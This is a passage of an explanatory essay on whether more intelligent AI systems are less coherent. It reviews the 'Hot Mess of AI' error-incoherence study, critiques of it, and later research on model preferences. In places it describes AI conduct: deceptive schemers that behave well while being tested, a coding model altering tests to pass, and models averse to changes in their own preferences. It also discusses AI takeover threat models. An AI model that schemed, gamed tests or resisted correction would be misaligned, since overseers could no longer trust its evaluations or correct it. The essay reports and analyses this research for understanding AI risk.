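These parts can have different answers. Taken literally, the first is trivial, because Shah's twitching robot optimises a fixed utility function perfectly, but a rater would more naturally take it to be about pursuing a single goal. The second allows any number of compatible goals, which is closer to preference consistency. The third concerns self-defeating behaviour, as when a system loses its long-horizon coherence. A doctor who also gardens, sings and coaches a football team does badly on the first part but may do well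 on the other two. Someone whose only ambition is to write a novel, but who starts a new one every January and abandons it by March, does well on the first and badly on the third.

One commenter made a similar distinction in the discussion under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a February 2026 critique. The first two parts suggest an agent with a specific, well-defined goal, while the third concerns whether elements within the agent push in different directions. If the raters were thinking of the first two, their rankings are unsurprising, because a more intelligent agent can pursue more goals, and more complicated ones, without being any worse at pursuing them.

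Coherence in the third sense can also fall as capability rises. Another commenter thought that Google was probably more coherent when it had fewer than ten employees, although it can do far more now. The commenter also described learning theorems from a textbook without connecting them to anything else, which lets a student solve more problems but leaves their knowledge as a whole less well integrated.

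Such a ranking may overstate the coherence of simple things. A thermostat appears to have the single goal of keeping a steady temperature, but if someone puts a hot lamp beside it, it will turn off the heating in a freezing house, and it will never learn to do otherwise. It seems to have a coherent goal only because people usually install it where its one reaction is useful. Observers can also fault more capable things for more mistakes. A person who heats a room with the window open has overlooked an easy fix that a thermostat could not have made.

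Sohl-Dickstein himself raised the possibility that observers fail to understand what smarter creatures are doing. Crows might be as coherent as sea anemones, he wrote, but people can make sense of fewer of the crows' actions. A crow that hides food, digs it up and hides it somewhere else may look indecisive to anyone who didn't notice another crow watching. A superintelligence's plans could look confused to people for the same reason. Yudkowsky's argument has the opposite weakness, because he expects people to see no inconsistency in a superintelligence even if it has some. In both cases, people's observations are poor evidence of how coherent the system is.

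Better measures would avoid some of these problems. Sohl-Dickstein proposed measuring intelligence by the amount of computation used to train a model, or by an animal's brain size relative to that expected for its body. To measure coherence, he proposed finding the resource that limits an organism or organisation, such as food, time or money, and estimating how much of it goes to activities with no direct link to survival, reproduction or the organisation's mission. This estimate still requires judgement, because a kitten's play could count as waste or as practice for hunting, and a charity's fundraising could count as a distraction from its mission or as necessary to it.

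### Are optimisers rare?

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, presents a mathematical argument for the theory alongside measurements of AI models' errors. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning that a rule takes it from each state to the next. The model processes the text so far, adds a word or part of a word, and repeats this with the longer text. This procedure does not by itself make the model an optimiser, which is a system that works towards the lowest value of some fixed quantity, called a loss. Developers have to train it to act as an optimiser, and also to do what people intend. Hägele and colleagues consider it unclear which kind of training will prove more robust.

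They add that optimisers of a fixed loss have "measure zero" among dynamical systems. In other words, they are such a thin slice of the possibilities that a random choice would have no chance of landing on one. A system with only two numbers in its state shows why. Suppose *x* and *y* change at these rates:

rate of change of *x* = *ax* + *by*

rate of change of *y* = *cx* + *dy*

A loss is like a landscape that the system moves across. The system takes the steepest way downhill on some fixed landscape only if *b* equals *c*. If the four numbers were drawn at random from a continuous range, the chance of an exact match would be zero. With *b* = 1, *c* = −1 and the other two numbers at 0, the state moves in a circle for ever, which it could not do if it were always going downhill. A system of the same kind with 1,000 numbers in its state would need 499,500 such matches. In a plain-language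 version of the paper, Hägele and colleagues write that the number of constraints needed for steady progress towards a goal often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

However, the conclusion depends on a strict definition of an optimiser. Suppose that *a* and *d* are −1, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0. Wherever this system starts, it moves steadily closer to the point where *x* and *y* are both zero, even though it does not take the steepest way down any landscape. It would still do so if the four numbers changed slightly. Systems that merely make reliable progress towards a target are therefore not vanishingly rare, at least in this simple case, and a dangerous machine would not have to take the steepest route.

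*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* gives a more general reply, quoted from Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. Systems that can write grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero among dynamical systems, so by the same reasoning nobody should expect a language model to produce a correct sentence. Language models do so because developers train them towards the behaviour they want rather than picking systems at random.

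This reply succeeds, and it resembles Thorstad's objection to theorems about power-seeking. We learn little about which goals training will produce by counting possible goals, or about whether it will produce an optimiser by counting possible systems. Anyone who rejects forecasts based on one of these counts should be wary of forecasts based on the other.

Sohl-Dickstein has better reasons for thinking that training may fail to make systems coherent. Developers first train a language model to predict text, but people mostly use it for quite different tasks, so the original objective no longer describes what the model is doing. Reinforcement learning often has no fixed objective either. In one common method, a component called the actor chooses actions while another, the critic, estimates how good they are. Both are learning, so the standard for a good action keeps shifting. He argues that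 even evolution does not optimise anything fixed. Peacocks' tails, for example, help individual males win mates at the expense of the species.

Errors can also build up over a long task. If each of 100 steps adds an independent random error with a variance of 1, the total variance is 100. If the system halves its accumulated deviation before each new step, the variance never rises above 4/3. Coherence over long periods therefore depends heavily on a system's ability to notice and correct its mistakes. Hägele and colleagues point out that correction is often impractical in the real world, where an agent cannot take back a payment or an email. But an agent can often make up for a mistake it cannot undo, for example by sending a second email.

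These arguments support the modest claim that coherence takes effort. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* accepts that this may be true but notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are making that effort, because they want systems that can reliably solve very hard problems over long periods.

### Less coherent but more effective

Even if the hot mess theory is true, more intelligent systems could still be more dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein explains why in a caveat to his own conclusion. The capability that an agent actually brings to bear on a goal is roughly

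effective capability = total capability × fraction applied coherently

An agent with a capability of 10 that applies 80 per cent of it coherently has an effective capability of 8. An agent with a capability of 100 that applies only 30 per cent of it coherently has an effective capability of 30. The second agent is much less coherent but nearly four times as effective. Its coherence would have to fall to 8 per cent for the two to be equally effective.

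The hot mess theory is therefore reassuring only if coherence falls proportionally faster than capability rises. If the trend in this example continued, another tenfold rise in capability would reduce the coherent fraction from 30 to about 11 per cent, but effective capability would still rise from 30 to about 112. The survey does not give the actual rate, because it ranks 60 entities by coherence without measuring how much they differ. Sohl-Dickstein thought researchers could and should measure effective capability directly.

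Another problem with the survey is that raters had to judge intelligence as raw capability and, as far as possible, ignore how effectively an entity used it. Arguments about AI takeover, and most of the commercial interest in AI, concern effective capability instead.

The formula works well for jobs that divide into independent pieces, where an agent that wastes 70 per cent of its effort still gets 30 per cent of the work done. In a long, secret plan that one lapse could ruin, poor coherence would be a much greater handicap than the formula implies. The formula also counts misdirected effort as merely wasted, though an erratic system with great power could do serious damage by accident.

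Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, made the broader objection in a 2023 comment. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* calls that comment a sufficient refutation of Sohl-Dickstein's essay. Gwern rewrote the essay's argument as if amoebae were assessing the danger from humans. Humans are far less consistent than amoebae, so by the essay's logic amoebae should have little to fear from them, yet people routinely kill amoebae with soap and bleach, often without noticing. Gwern added that the US Congress may rank near the bottom for coherence but still passes laws that bind both Sohl-Dickstein and Gwern. The theory would be reassuring only if it showed how fast incoherence must grow to offset a growing advantage in power, and that existing estimates of an agent's power don't already account for its incoherence.

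Gwern's parody shows that incoherence doesn't make a system safe, but it doesn't disprove the theory that smarter systems are less coherent. It also relies on an enormous gap in power. The first AI systems to exceed human abilities might have a much smaller advantage, and their lapses could then give people a chance to stop them. The person wiping down a kitchen in the parody is also coherent enough to finish the job, however muddled the rest of their life may be. An AI would likewise need some coherence to carry out a deliberate takeover.

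### Could the trend reverse?

Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that the relationship might not hold at some level of intelligence. A sufficiently intelligent system might examine its own behaviour and make itself more coherent, as people perhaps do when they set up organisations with a clear mission. This might be easier for an AI than for a person, since software is easier to change than a brain. But Bales's arguments about the downsides of consistency apply here too. An agent that already gets most of what it wants may have better uses for its effort than making its goals consistent.

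Sohl-Dickstein wrote that if intelligence and coherence began to rise together, people should worry more about AI that competently pursues the wrong goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* found no consistent relationship between a model's size and how erratic its errors are. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), however, concludes that coherence improves with scale and with explicit training, although models' personas still drift during long conversations. Part of its evidence is that larger models have more consistent preferences. That is not quite the change Sohl-Dickstein described, because a model could have consistent preferences and still fail to act on them for long enough to achieve anything.

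## What did measuring the errors of AI models show?

The 2023 survey recorded people's opinions about how coherent various animals, organisations and AI models were. For *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues gave AI models the same questions many times and measured how much their mistakes varied. They did the work in an Anthropic fellowship programme in summer 2025 and presented it at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026. Their firmest finding is that errors are less consistent on questions where models reason for longer. Larger models made more consistent errors in some tests and less consistent ones in others.

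### Bias and variance

The thermometer that always reads two degrees too high has an error that is all bias, the gap between its average reading and the truth. Another thermometer might be right on average but jump a few degrees either way at each reading, and its error is all variance. If error means the average squared distance from the right answer, the two parts add up exactly:

error = bias² + variance

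Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error

For a set of questions, the measure is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors. Statisticians normally use this split to study a training method, by training a model several times and measuring how much its predictions change. Here each model stayed fixed, and the tests varied only the random numbers used to generate its answers and, in some cases, the sample questions in the prompt.

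The measure is easiest to understand for a single item that a model either passes or fails. Count a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, and suppose that the model passes with probability *p*. Its average result is *p* and the target is 1, so

bias² = (1 − *p*)²

variance = *p*(1 − *p*)

error = (1 − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*) = 1 − *p*

Dividing the variance by the error gives an error-incoherence of *p*, the model's pass rate. A model that passes 90 per cent of the time scores 0.9, and one that passes 10 per cent of the time scores 0.1. The more dependable model scores as more "incoherent" because its rare failures differ from its usual results.

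With more than one item, the score depends on how the failures are spread:

| Model's results | Overall pass rate | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes 90% of the items and always fails the other 10% | 90% | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes every item 90% of the time | 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Passes every item half the time | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

For pass-or-fail items, error-incoherence is the chance that a model will pass when it retries a randomly chosen item it failed. This is useful to anyone deciding whether to rerun a failed job, but it doesn't measure how often jobs fail. The first two models in the table have different scores but fail equally often. The score also doesn't explain the failures. The first model might have some aim of its own that interferes with a tenth of the items, or it might never have learned how to do them.

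### At least thirty attempts at each question

The main tests used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3, a family of openly available models. All of them can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer.

Two of the tests were multiple choice: GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge. For each question, Hägele and colleagues used ten prompts with different sets of sample questions and took three answers with each prompt, for a total of 30. They limited MMLU to 5,700 questions to save computation. They asked the Anthropic and OpenAI models for a probability for each option, so that a model could indicate uncertainty instead of guessing. In a check with 100 answers per question from o3-mini, the overall estimates stabilised at about 30 answers per question, though estimates for single questions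 did not necessarily stabilise by then.

SWE-bench is a coding benchmark in which an agent has to fix a real software problem, and automatic tests check the result. The researchers ran each model 30 times on each of 500 tasks and recorded which tests passed. For the coding score, they applied the pass-or-fail calculation above to each test and averaged the results within each task.

They also used an existing set of safety questions, such as whether a model would accept changes to its objectives. On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every attempt. The researchers chose this question because its variance was among the highest in the set.

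### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions in each test by how long a model reasoned on average, divided them into equal groups and calculated each group's error-incoherence. Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length across the models and kinds of task. In SWE-bench, where they counted the agent's actions instead, o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest and rose fastest. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of every size had nearly the same error-incoherence at a given reasoning length, though the larger ones got more questions right.

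They also asked some of the safety questions without answer options, which left no right answer to measure bias against. For these, they used another model to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how far the 30 lists spread out. The spread increased with the length of the reasoning, with a few exceptions.

A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* thought the result was obvious because harder tasks cause more mistakes, which will make up more of the error unless deliberate misbehaviour increases too. But this assumes that ordinary mistakes are all variance. The result could have gone the other way, since a model that has learned a false fact may repeat it every time, and a single pass-or-fail item gets a lower incoherence score when it is harder.

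Mistakes in the answer keys might explain some of the difference between easy and hard questions. Hägele and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that there are none. If a key is wrong about a few easy questions, a model that knows the subject will be marked wrong on exactly those questions at every attempt, and all of that error will count as bias. On harder questions, where the model makes many real mistakes, the same few mistakes in the key would hardly affect the measurement.

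Longer reasoning might also only reflect harder questions, since the models were less accurate on the questions that took them longest. To control for this, the researchers compared attempts at the same question, separating those with more reasoning than the median from those with less. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, although the two groups were about equally accurate. SWE-bench showed the same pattern when they divided the runs by number of actions.

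A second critic replied that comparing attempts at one question does not rule out the question itself as the explanation. Short plausible arguments may lead to only one or two of the options, while long ones could lead to any of them. Suppose a model is right 60 per cent of the time however long it reasons. Its wrong answers are all B when it reasons briefly, but are spread evenly over B, C and D when it reasons at length. If we measure squared error across the four options, the short attempts score 0.6 and the long ones about 0.73, a difference that would come more from the question than from the model.

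The only test in which the researchers changed the amount of reasoning themselves gives another reason for caution. They raised each model's reasoning budget, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers. Accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If long reasoning itself made errors erratic, a larger budget should have raised error-incoherence. It seems more likely that models reason at length when they are already unsure or have gone wrong. For instance, a coding agent that breaks something early needs extra actions to repair it.

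Hägele and colleagues suspect that larger budgets help because they give a model more room to go back and correct itself, but they could not confirm this. They counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" in its reasoning, which may mark a second thought. The count had no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA, and on MMLU higher counts were associated with less consistent errors.

The correlation between longer thinking and inconsistency may be enough for forecasting, whatever causes the inconsistency. Models think longest on hard tasks, so people should expect erratic failures there.

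### Averaging several answers

Errors that vary between attempts are also the easiest to reduce. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaged the model's probabilities over groups of up to 32 answers, a technique called ensembling. In theory, averaging *E* answers divides the variance by *E* and leaves the bias unchanged, and the measurements matched this. In the pass-or-fail case with *p* = 0.5, averaging 32 results leaves the bias² at 0.25 and cuts the variance from 0.25 to about 0.008, so error-incoherence falls from 0.5 to 0.03.

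The same model, with the same aims, can therefore look incoherent when people use one answer at a time and very consistent when they average many. Averaging doesn't remove bias, so a system built from many copies of a model would make mostly systematic mistakes.

### Are larger models more consistent?

Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, with up to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They consider size an imperfect proxy for intelligence. They grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models did better in every group. Their errors were also more consistent on the easiest questions, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Results for two other model families were similar, except that Meta's Llama3 showed no rise on the hardest MMLU questions.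 Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence much better than model size did.

A model's error-incoherence can rise even as its answers become less erratic. Suppose a larger model cuts the bias² on some hard questions from 0.20 to 0.05 and the variance from 0.10 to 0.05. Its total error falls by two thirds, but its error-incoherence rises from 0.33 to 0.5 because bias² fell proportionally more than variance. Qwen3 followed this pattern on the hardest questions.

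The choice of formula can exaggerate the effect. For multiple-choice questions, the main score replaces squared distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This version averages a model's answers by multiplying probabilities, which pushes the average strongly towards the most common answer. Suppose a model picks the right option in 18 of 30 attempts and the same wrong option in the other 12. With squared error, it scores 0.6. With the KL formula, and the tiny number the researchers add to each probability to avoid zeros, the average is almost exactly the right answer, so nearly all the error counts as variance and the score is above 0.99. A weaker model that picked the right option 12 times and the same wrong option 18 times would score about 0.67 with the KL formula.

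Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, also found cases where the measure used by Hägele and colleagues gives results that contradict ordinary intuition. When they reanalysed the raw data from Hägele and colleagues' paper, most conventional measures showed larger models to be more consistent. That does not refute the paper's result, because answers can vary less overall while variance makes up more of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues also ran the analysis with squared error and report qualitatively similar results. But whether larger models behave more erratically depends on the total amount of variation, which was lower in larger models by most conventional measures.

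### A model trained to be an optimiser

The clearest effect of model size came from an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues wrote a simple program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function by taking short steps downhill. They recorded 20,000 runs of 4,096 steps each and trained small models to predict the next step from the current position. The models had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, far fewer than any commercial language model. The researchers then ran each model for 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting points and measured how far from the bottom it ended up and whether it missed in a consistent direction.

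Larger models got closer to the bottom, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to follow it reliably over many steps. If that also held for powerful AI systems, they would tend to fail by making mistakes while pursuing the right goal rather than by skilfully pursuing a wrong one.

RobertM, who wrote *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that the small models' bias came from a lack of ability. He argued that a model that gets stuck halfway down has not adopted a different destination, so its bias is nothing like misalignment. Sohl-Dickstein replied that he found the distinction confusing, because a lack of ability can itself cause a tendency to behave in a certain way. He also defended toy systems, saying that trends in the performance of small models have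 often continued up to intelligent ones, and that he expects such measurements to predict a superintelligence's errors better than thought experiments do. Another commenter, David Johnston, took the result as some evidence that models learn the right target first, but was unsure how strong that evidence was.

RobertM's objection seems right, because every path in the training data led to the same point. The game-playing program could learn to run to the right because the coin was always there, so running right and reaching the coin earned the same reward. The small models had no such alternative goal to learn. The experiment shows how well they imitated an optimiser, but it could not have shown larger models acquiring a wrong goal, even if larger models are prone to that.

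RobertM also criticised the paper for selective emphasis. According to the abstract, larger models were more incoherent "in several settings", but in most of the experiments error-incoherence stayed level or fell as models grew. With Google's Gemma3 models, for example, it fell in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest. RobertM originally wrote that coherence had improved with size in almost every experiment, but softened this after Johnston pointed out that the results were more mixed.

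Sohl-Dickstein answered that the balance depends on how one weighs the experiments, since two of the three kinds of evidence in the paper's main comparison, the 2023 survey and the artificial task, show a clear rise in incoherence. But the third kind, which comes from language models answering real questions, deserves the most weight, and its results are mixed. His own summary, that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent on a fixed task, is more modest than the abstract.

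He infers from this and the result about length that smarter models will make more incoherent errors as people give them longer and more complex work. This assumes that the new tasks will be as hard for those models as today's hard tasks are for today's models. If models improve faster than people's demands on them, more of their work will resemble the easy questions, on which larger models made more consistent errors.

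### The dispute over the word "incoherence"

RobertM complained that the paper and its publicity switched between the technical meaning of "incoherent" and the ordinary one, in which an incoherent agent is muddled or works against itself. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost always right, yet its incoherence score is above 0.999 out of 1 because nearly all of its error is variance. By the technical definition, RobertM argued, a superintelligence that completely dominated humanity could count as more incoherent than people. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent.

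One of the paper's authors conceded much of this in the comments. They suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name and listed two other kinds of coherence that the study had not measured: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single attempt are related. They also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially of superintelligence.

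The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence". Hägele and colleagues originally wrote in the abstract that models become more incoherent the longer they reason. They now write that the models' failures become more incoherent, and they reworded their blog post in the same way. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the post, which he said they had put together much more hastily than the paper.

Sohl-Dickstein still held that the measure matters for safety. He said he would much rather have RobertM's model with tiny bias and larger variance. If it pursued a goal that nobody had trained it to pursue, that goal would probably differ between copies and change over time, so the bad behaviour would be less likely to accumulate.

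That does not help against a takeover by a single copy. In the earlier example, one run in 10,000 formed a dangerous plan and kept to it. If good behaviour counts as a pass, *p* is 0.9999, and so is the error-incoherence. This score is close to the maximum, even though each dangerous run was coherent throughout. Comparing the outcomes of separate attempts cannot show how well a system sticks to a plan within a single attempt.

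RobertM had also pointed out that AI companies are working hard to build coherent systems. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this confuses the amount of error with its composition. Companies try to reduce all errors, and he sees no meaningful pressure on the ratio of bias to variance. A perfectly trained model would be a perfect optimiser, but it would also have exactly the goal its developers trained it to have, so what matters is how an imperfect model falls short.

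He is right that better performance need not change the ratio. But some methods affect variance more than bias. For example, training a model to favour the answers it already gives most often makes it more consistent without teaching it anything new. The ratio may therefore depend on which methods developers use, and measurements from 2025 may not hold for models trained differently.

### Known answers and hidden goals

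Bias is the distance from a target, so Hägele and colleagues could measure it only on tasks with known right answers, such as exam questions and coding tests. But the danger in the paperclip story comes from a goal that the developers don't know about, and such a goal might never affect an exam result. Bostrom's pi-calculating machine, for example, would try to answer a chemistry exam correctly while it was still weak.

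RobertM accordingly accused the paper of ruling out deceptive schemers by assumption. These are AI systems that behave well under observation so that they can pursue other goals later. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a schemer consistently brings about an outcome that people do not want, so its failures would count as bias. That is true once it acts on its goal, but during a test it would have reason to give the right answers. Its only errors would then be unintended mistakes, which could easily be erratic. RobertM wrote that such systems would look "'incoherent' but friendly while you're measuring them".

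Johnston offered a partial defence of the inference from test results. Some people expect an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its good aims do. Such an AI would know the best way to reach its wrong goal and would normally take it, so its failures should be consistent. Finding mostly erratic failures is some evidence that current models are not like that. The argument is sound for models whose answers reveal their goals, but it gives little information about a model capable enough to hide them, so it is better evidence about the models of 2025 than about a superintelligence.

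Known answers also conceal mistakes in the training objective. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts:

bias = deviation from the training objective + deviation of that objective from what people intended

A coding model that learned to alter the tests would illustrate the second part of the bias. It would pass the tests on every attempt, so its error would be zero if passing them were the objective. But its users wanted working software, and measured against that, its error would be large and entirely bias. The researchers believe that their own tasks had no serious faults of this kind, so their results concern only the variance and the first part of the bias.

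Better training reduces variance and deviation from the objective, but it cannot correct the objective. Suppose a faulty objective contributes a bias of 0.1, or 0.01 when squared, and there is no other bias. With a variance of 0.04, the error-incoherence is 0.8, and the model looks like a hot mess. If improvements cut the variance to 0.0001, the error-incoherence falls to about 0.01, and the model does the wrong thing almost every time. Hägele and colleagues' own reasoning therefore implies that more capable models will fail more coherently wherever the objective is wrong. Their advice on research priorities is based partly on this prediction.

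### Later models

Nobody appears to have repeated the whole study on the models of 2026. The closest work is the rest of that by Graham and colleagues, who argue that varied answers often have benign causes. A question may be ambiguous, or the model may have to choose without a preference. A related objection, from the comments on RobertM's critique, is that variation can be the best policy. For example, a good player of rock-paper-scissors chooses at random, and identical answers would be useless to a writer who wants fresh ideas from a model.

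To exclude such cases, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions with high stakes or clear-cut answers, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times, and another model sorted the replies into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at the same time. The 16 mainstream models, from GPT-4o mini to Claude Fable 5, rarely contradicted themselves. All 20 replies were compatible on 71 to 94 per cent of the questions, depending on the model.

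The test did detect severe inconsistency. A version of GPT-4.1 trained further on insecure code gave five incompatible identities when the researchers asked it 20 times to describe itself, while ordinary GPT-4.1 gave one. Some of the specially trained models had also become worse at arithmetic, so a general loss of ability may explain part of their inconsistency.

These findings are compatible with those from 2025, because a model that rarely contradicts itself on clear questions can still make erratic mistakes on hard ones. Graham and colleagues designed their test to flag only glaring incoherence, and they warn that a low score does not prove that a model is coherent.

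Tests of newer agents on longer tasks found much more variation. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) analyses 108 practical tasks that 22 leading models each attempted three times. In about 22 per cent of the combinations of model and task (515 of 2,376), the same model both succeeded and failed. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), results varied on 18 per cent of 50 repeated tasks for the steadiest model and 46 per cent for the least steady. Most of the variation came from a minority of tasks. In a larger set of 87 tasks, the least steady model's score on a typical task hardly changed.

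Neither study reports how much of the total error came from variance, so neither directly tests the central claim of the 2026 paper. Both also measure only whether results agree. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats agreement in results as separate from whether an agent takes similar steps each time, since an agent can reach the same result through different steps.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) comes closer to the result about reasoning length. Its agents had to choose between waiting and eating, and some of those that failed gave reasons in favour of both. This happened in 0.43 per cent of cases among the agents whose explanations had the fewest reasoning words, such as "because" or "but", and in 1.89 per cent among those with the most. The correlation was very weak, at 0.04 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It may also partly result from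 how reasoning was measured, because people use words like "but" when weighing two sides.

Other recent studies found systematic errors. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) examined tests that models have almost mastered and found that failures cluster on a few inputs. When it varied the numbers in mathematical problems, models failed repeatedly on particular values. This fits the earlier finding that errors are more consistent on easy questions. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), leading models were overconfident about future scientific advances and consistently overestimated how long these would take. Averaging many forecasts from one of these models would not correct this bias, because averaging removes only the variance.

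## Do current AI systems pursue lasting goals of their own?

A model could fail the same way every time without wanting anything, so measuring its errors cannot establish whether it has goals. A lasting goal of its own would be an aim that nobody assigned to it, that stayed the same across conversations, and that it kept pursuing through long stretches of work. Researchers have mostly studied these features separately, testing whether models' preferences are consistent, how long AI agents can stay on a task, and whether models pursue aims that nobody intended. Agents have become much better at staying on task, but the evidence that any of them has a lasting goal of its own is far weaker.

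### Are their preferences consistent?

For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed pairs of these descriptions to 23 language models and asked which event each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question with the options in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each option.

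They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce the choices. To allow for some randomness, they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², so that

P(model chooses *x* over *y*) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between two utilities into a probability. If *x* averages 2, *y* averages 1 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time. Circular preferences fit this formula badly, because no utility function can reproduce them.

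Larger models' preferences fitted a utility function more closely. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen trios of outcomes formed a preference cycle. Choosing by coin toss would produce cycles 25 per cent of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns of preference among three outcomes are circular. The utility that larger models assigned to a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its prizes, as expected utility theory requires. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

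Some of the preferences were unpleasant. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more averse to futures in which their own preferences had changed, which is roughly what Omohundro predicted. But most of them were also more averse to gaining power by force, and Mazeika and colleagues say their results do not show that models actively resist changes to their values.

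A model could pass most of these tests without wanting anything. It was trained on a great deal of human writing, which mostly treats peace as better than war and $100 as better than $1, and it could rank hundreds of outcomes consistently by reproducing that common view. Different companies' models had more similar utilities as the models grew, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because their training data overlap. Models learning the same view of what people prefer would explain the similarity at least as well as models developing goals of their own.

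The format also hides gaps in a model's preferences. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisive answers as a sign that those preferences are complete, but a model that may answer only "A" or "B" cannot decline to rank the options. Under the same rule, someone with no preference between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album might pick the album every time, and only a test like the extra dollar would reveal the gap.

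Another of their results suggests a kind of inconsistency. Offered $1,000 now or a larger sum up to five years later, GPT-4o discounted the future hyperbolically, which means that value falls quickly over the first months of delay and more slowly after that. Larger models fitted this curve better. Mazeika and colleagues emphasise that it gives the distant future considerable weight, but agents that discount this way tend to change their minds. Suppose an agent values a payment at

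amount / (1 + 0.1 × months of delay)

An agent might prefer $1,000 now to $1,500 in a year because it values the later payment at only about $682 today. If both payments are delayed by five years, it values them at about $143 and $183, so it plans to wait for the larger one. Once the five years have passed, it takes the $1,000 instead. If GPT-4o behaved like this, it would abandon its plans even if its preferences at any one moment were transitive.

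### The same question in an essay and a video script

If a model cared about something for its own sake, one would expect it to rank outcomes the same way whatever task it was doing. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 50 outcomes and five models, the strongest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models compared every pair of outcomes both when asked directly and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. Each model made 122,500 choices.

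The rankings kept broadly the same order across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between one context's ranking and another's, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But about 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and the rates at which models traded one outcome for another were even less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate in any context was 2.47 times the lowest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, for two when writing a video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

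These shifts were larger than rewording alone would explain. In a companion experiment, models ranked 15 countries on traits such as how democratic they were or how good their "vibes" were. For Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context significantly altered the choices in 37 per cent of comparisons, while paraphrasing did so in 10 per cent. The smallest of the five models was the least sensitive to context, and Claude was the most sensitive. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but the result suggests that larger models may not have steadier values even though they have fewer cycles.

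A model writing a Reddit post may be choosing what the post's author would say, without any change in its own preferences. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish this from a change in preferences, and argue that either way, a reassuring answer in a safety test may not hold in another context. The exchange rates are also fragile measurements because they are ratios of utilities measured from a zero point, so a very small change can double a utility near zero.

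Other studies find similar gaps between models' general answers and their particular choices. *Alignment Revisited* compares the principles a model endorses with what it chooses in concrete cases, and varies the wording of those cases, for example in a choice between two treatment programmes. In a review of earlier work, *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reports that models' stated and revealed preferences diverge substantially, and that how consistent their values appear depends strongly on how researchers ask about them.

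*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) applies a stricter numerical test. If a model judges item A to be worth $10 more than B, and B $5 more than C, it should judge A to be worth $15 more than C. The test checks whether any single set of dollar values can reproduce a model's average judgements, and the paper concludes that the judgements are inconsistent. But the models were using a description of another person to estimate what that person would want, so the result is better evidence about how reliable their estimates are than about their own preferences.

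Together, these studies suggest that large models have somewhat consistent preferences. The models rank very different outcomes in a stable order, but their finer trade-offs depend on what they are doing. A system that put one thing above everything else in every situation would not behave this way unless it was hiding that preference.

### How long can they stay on task?

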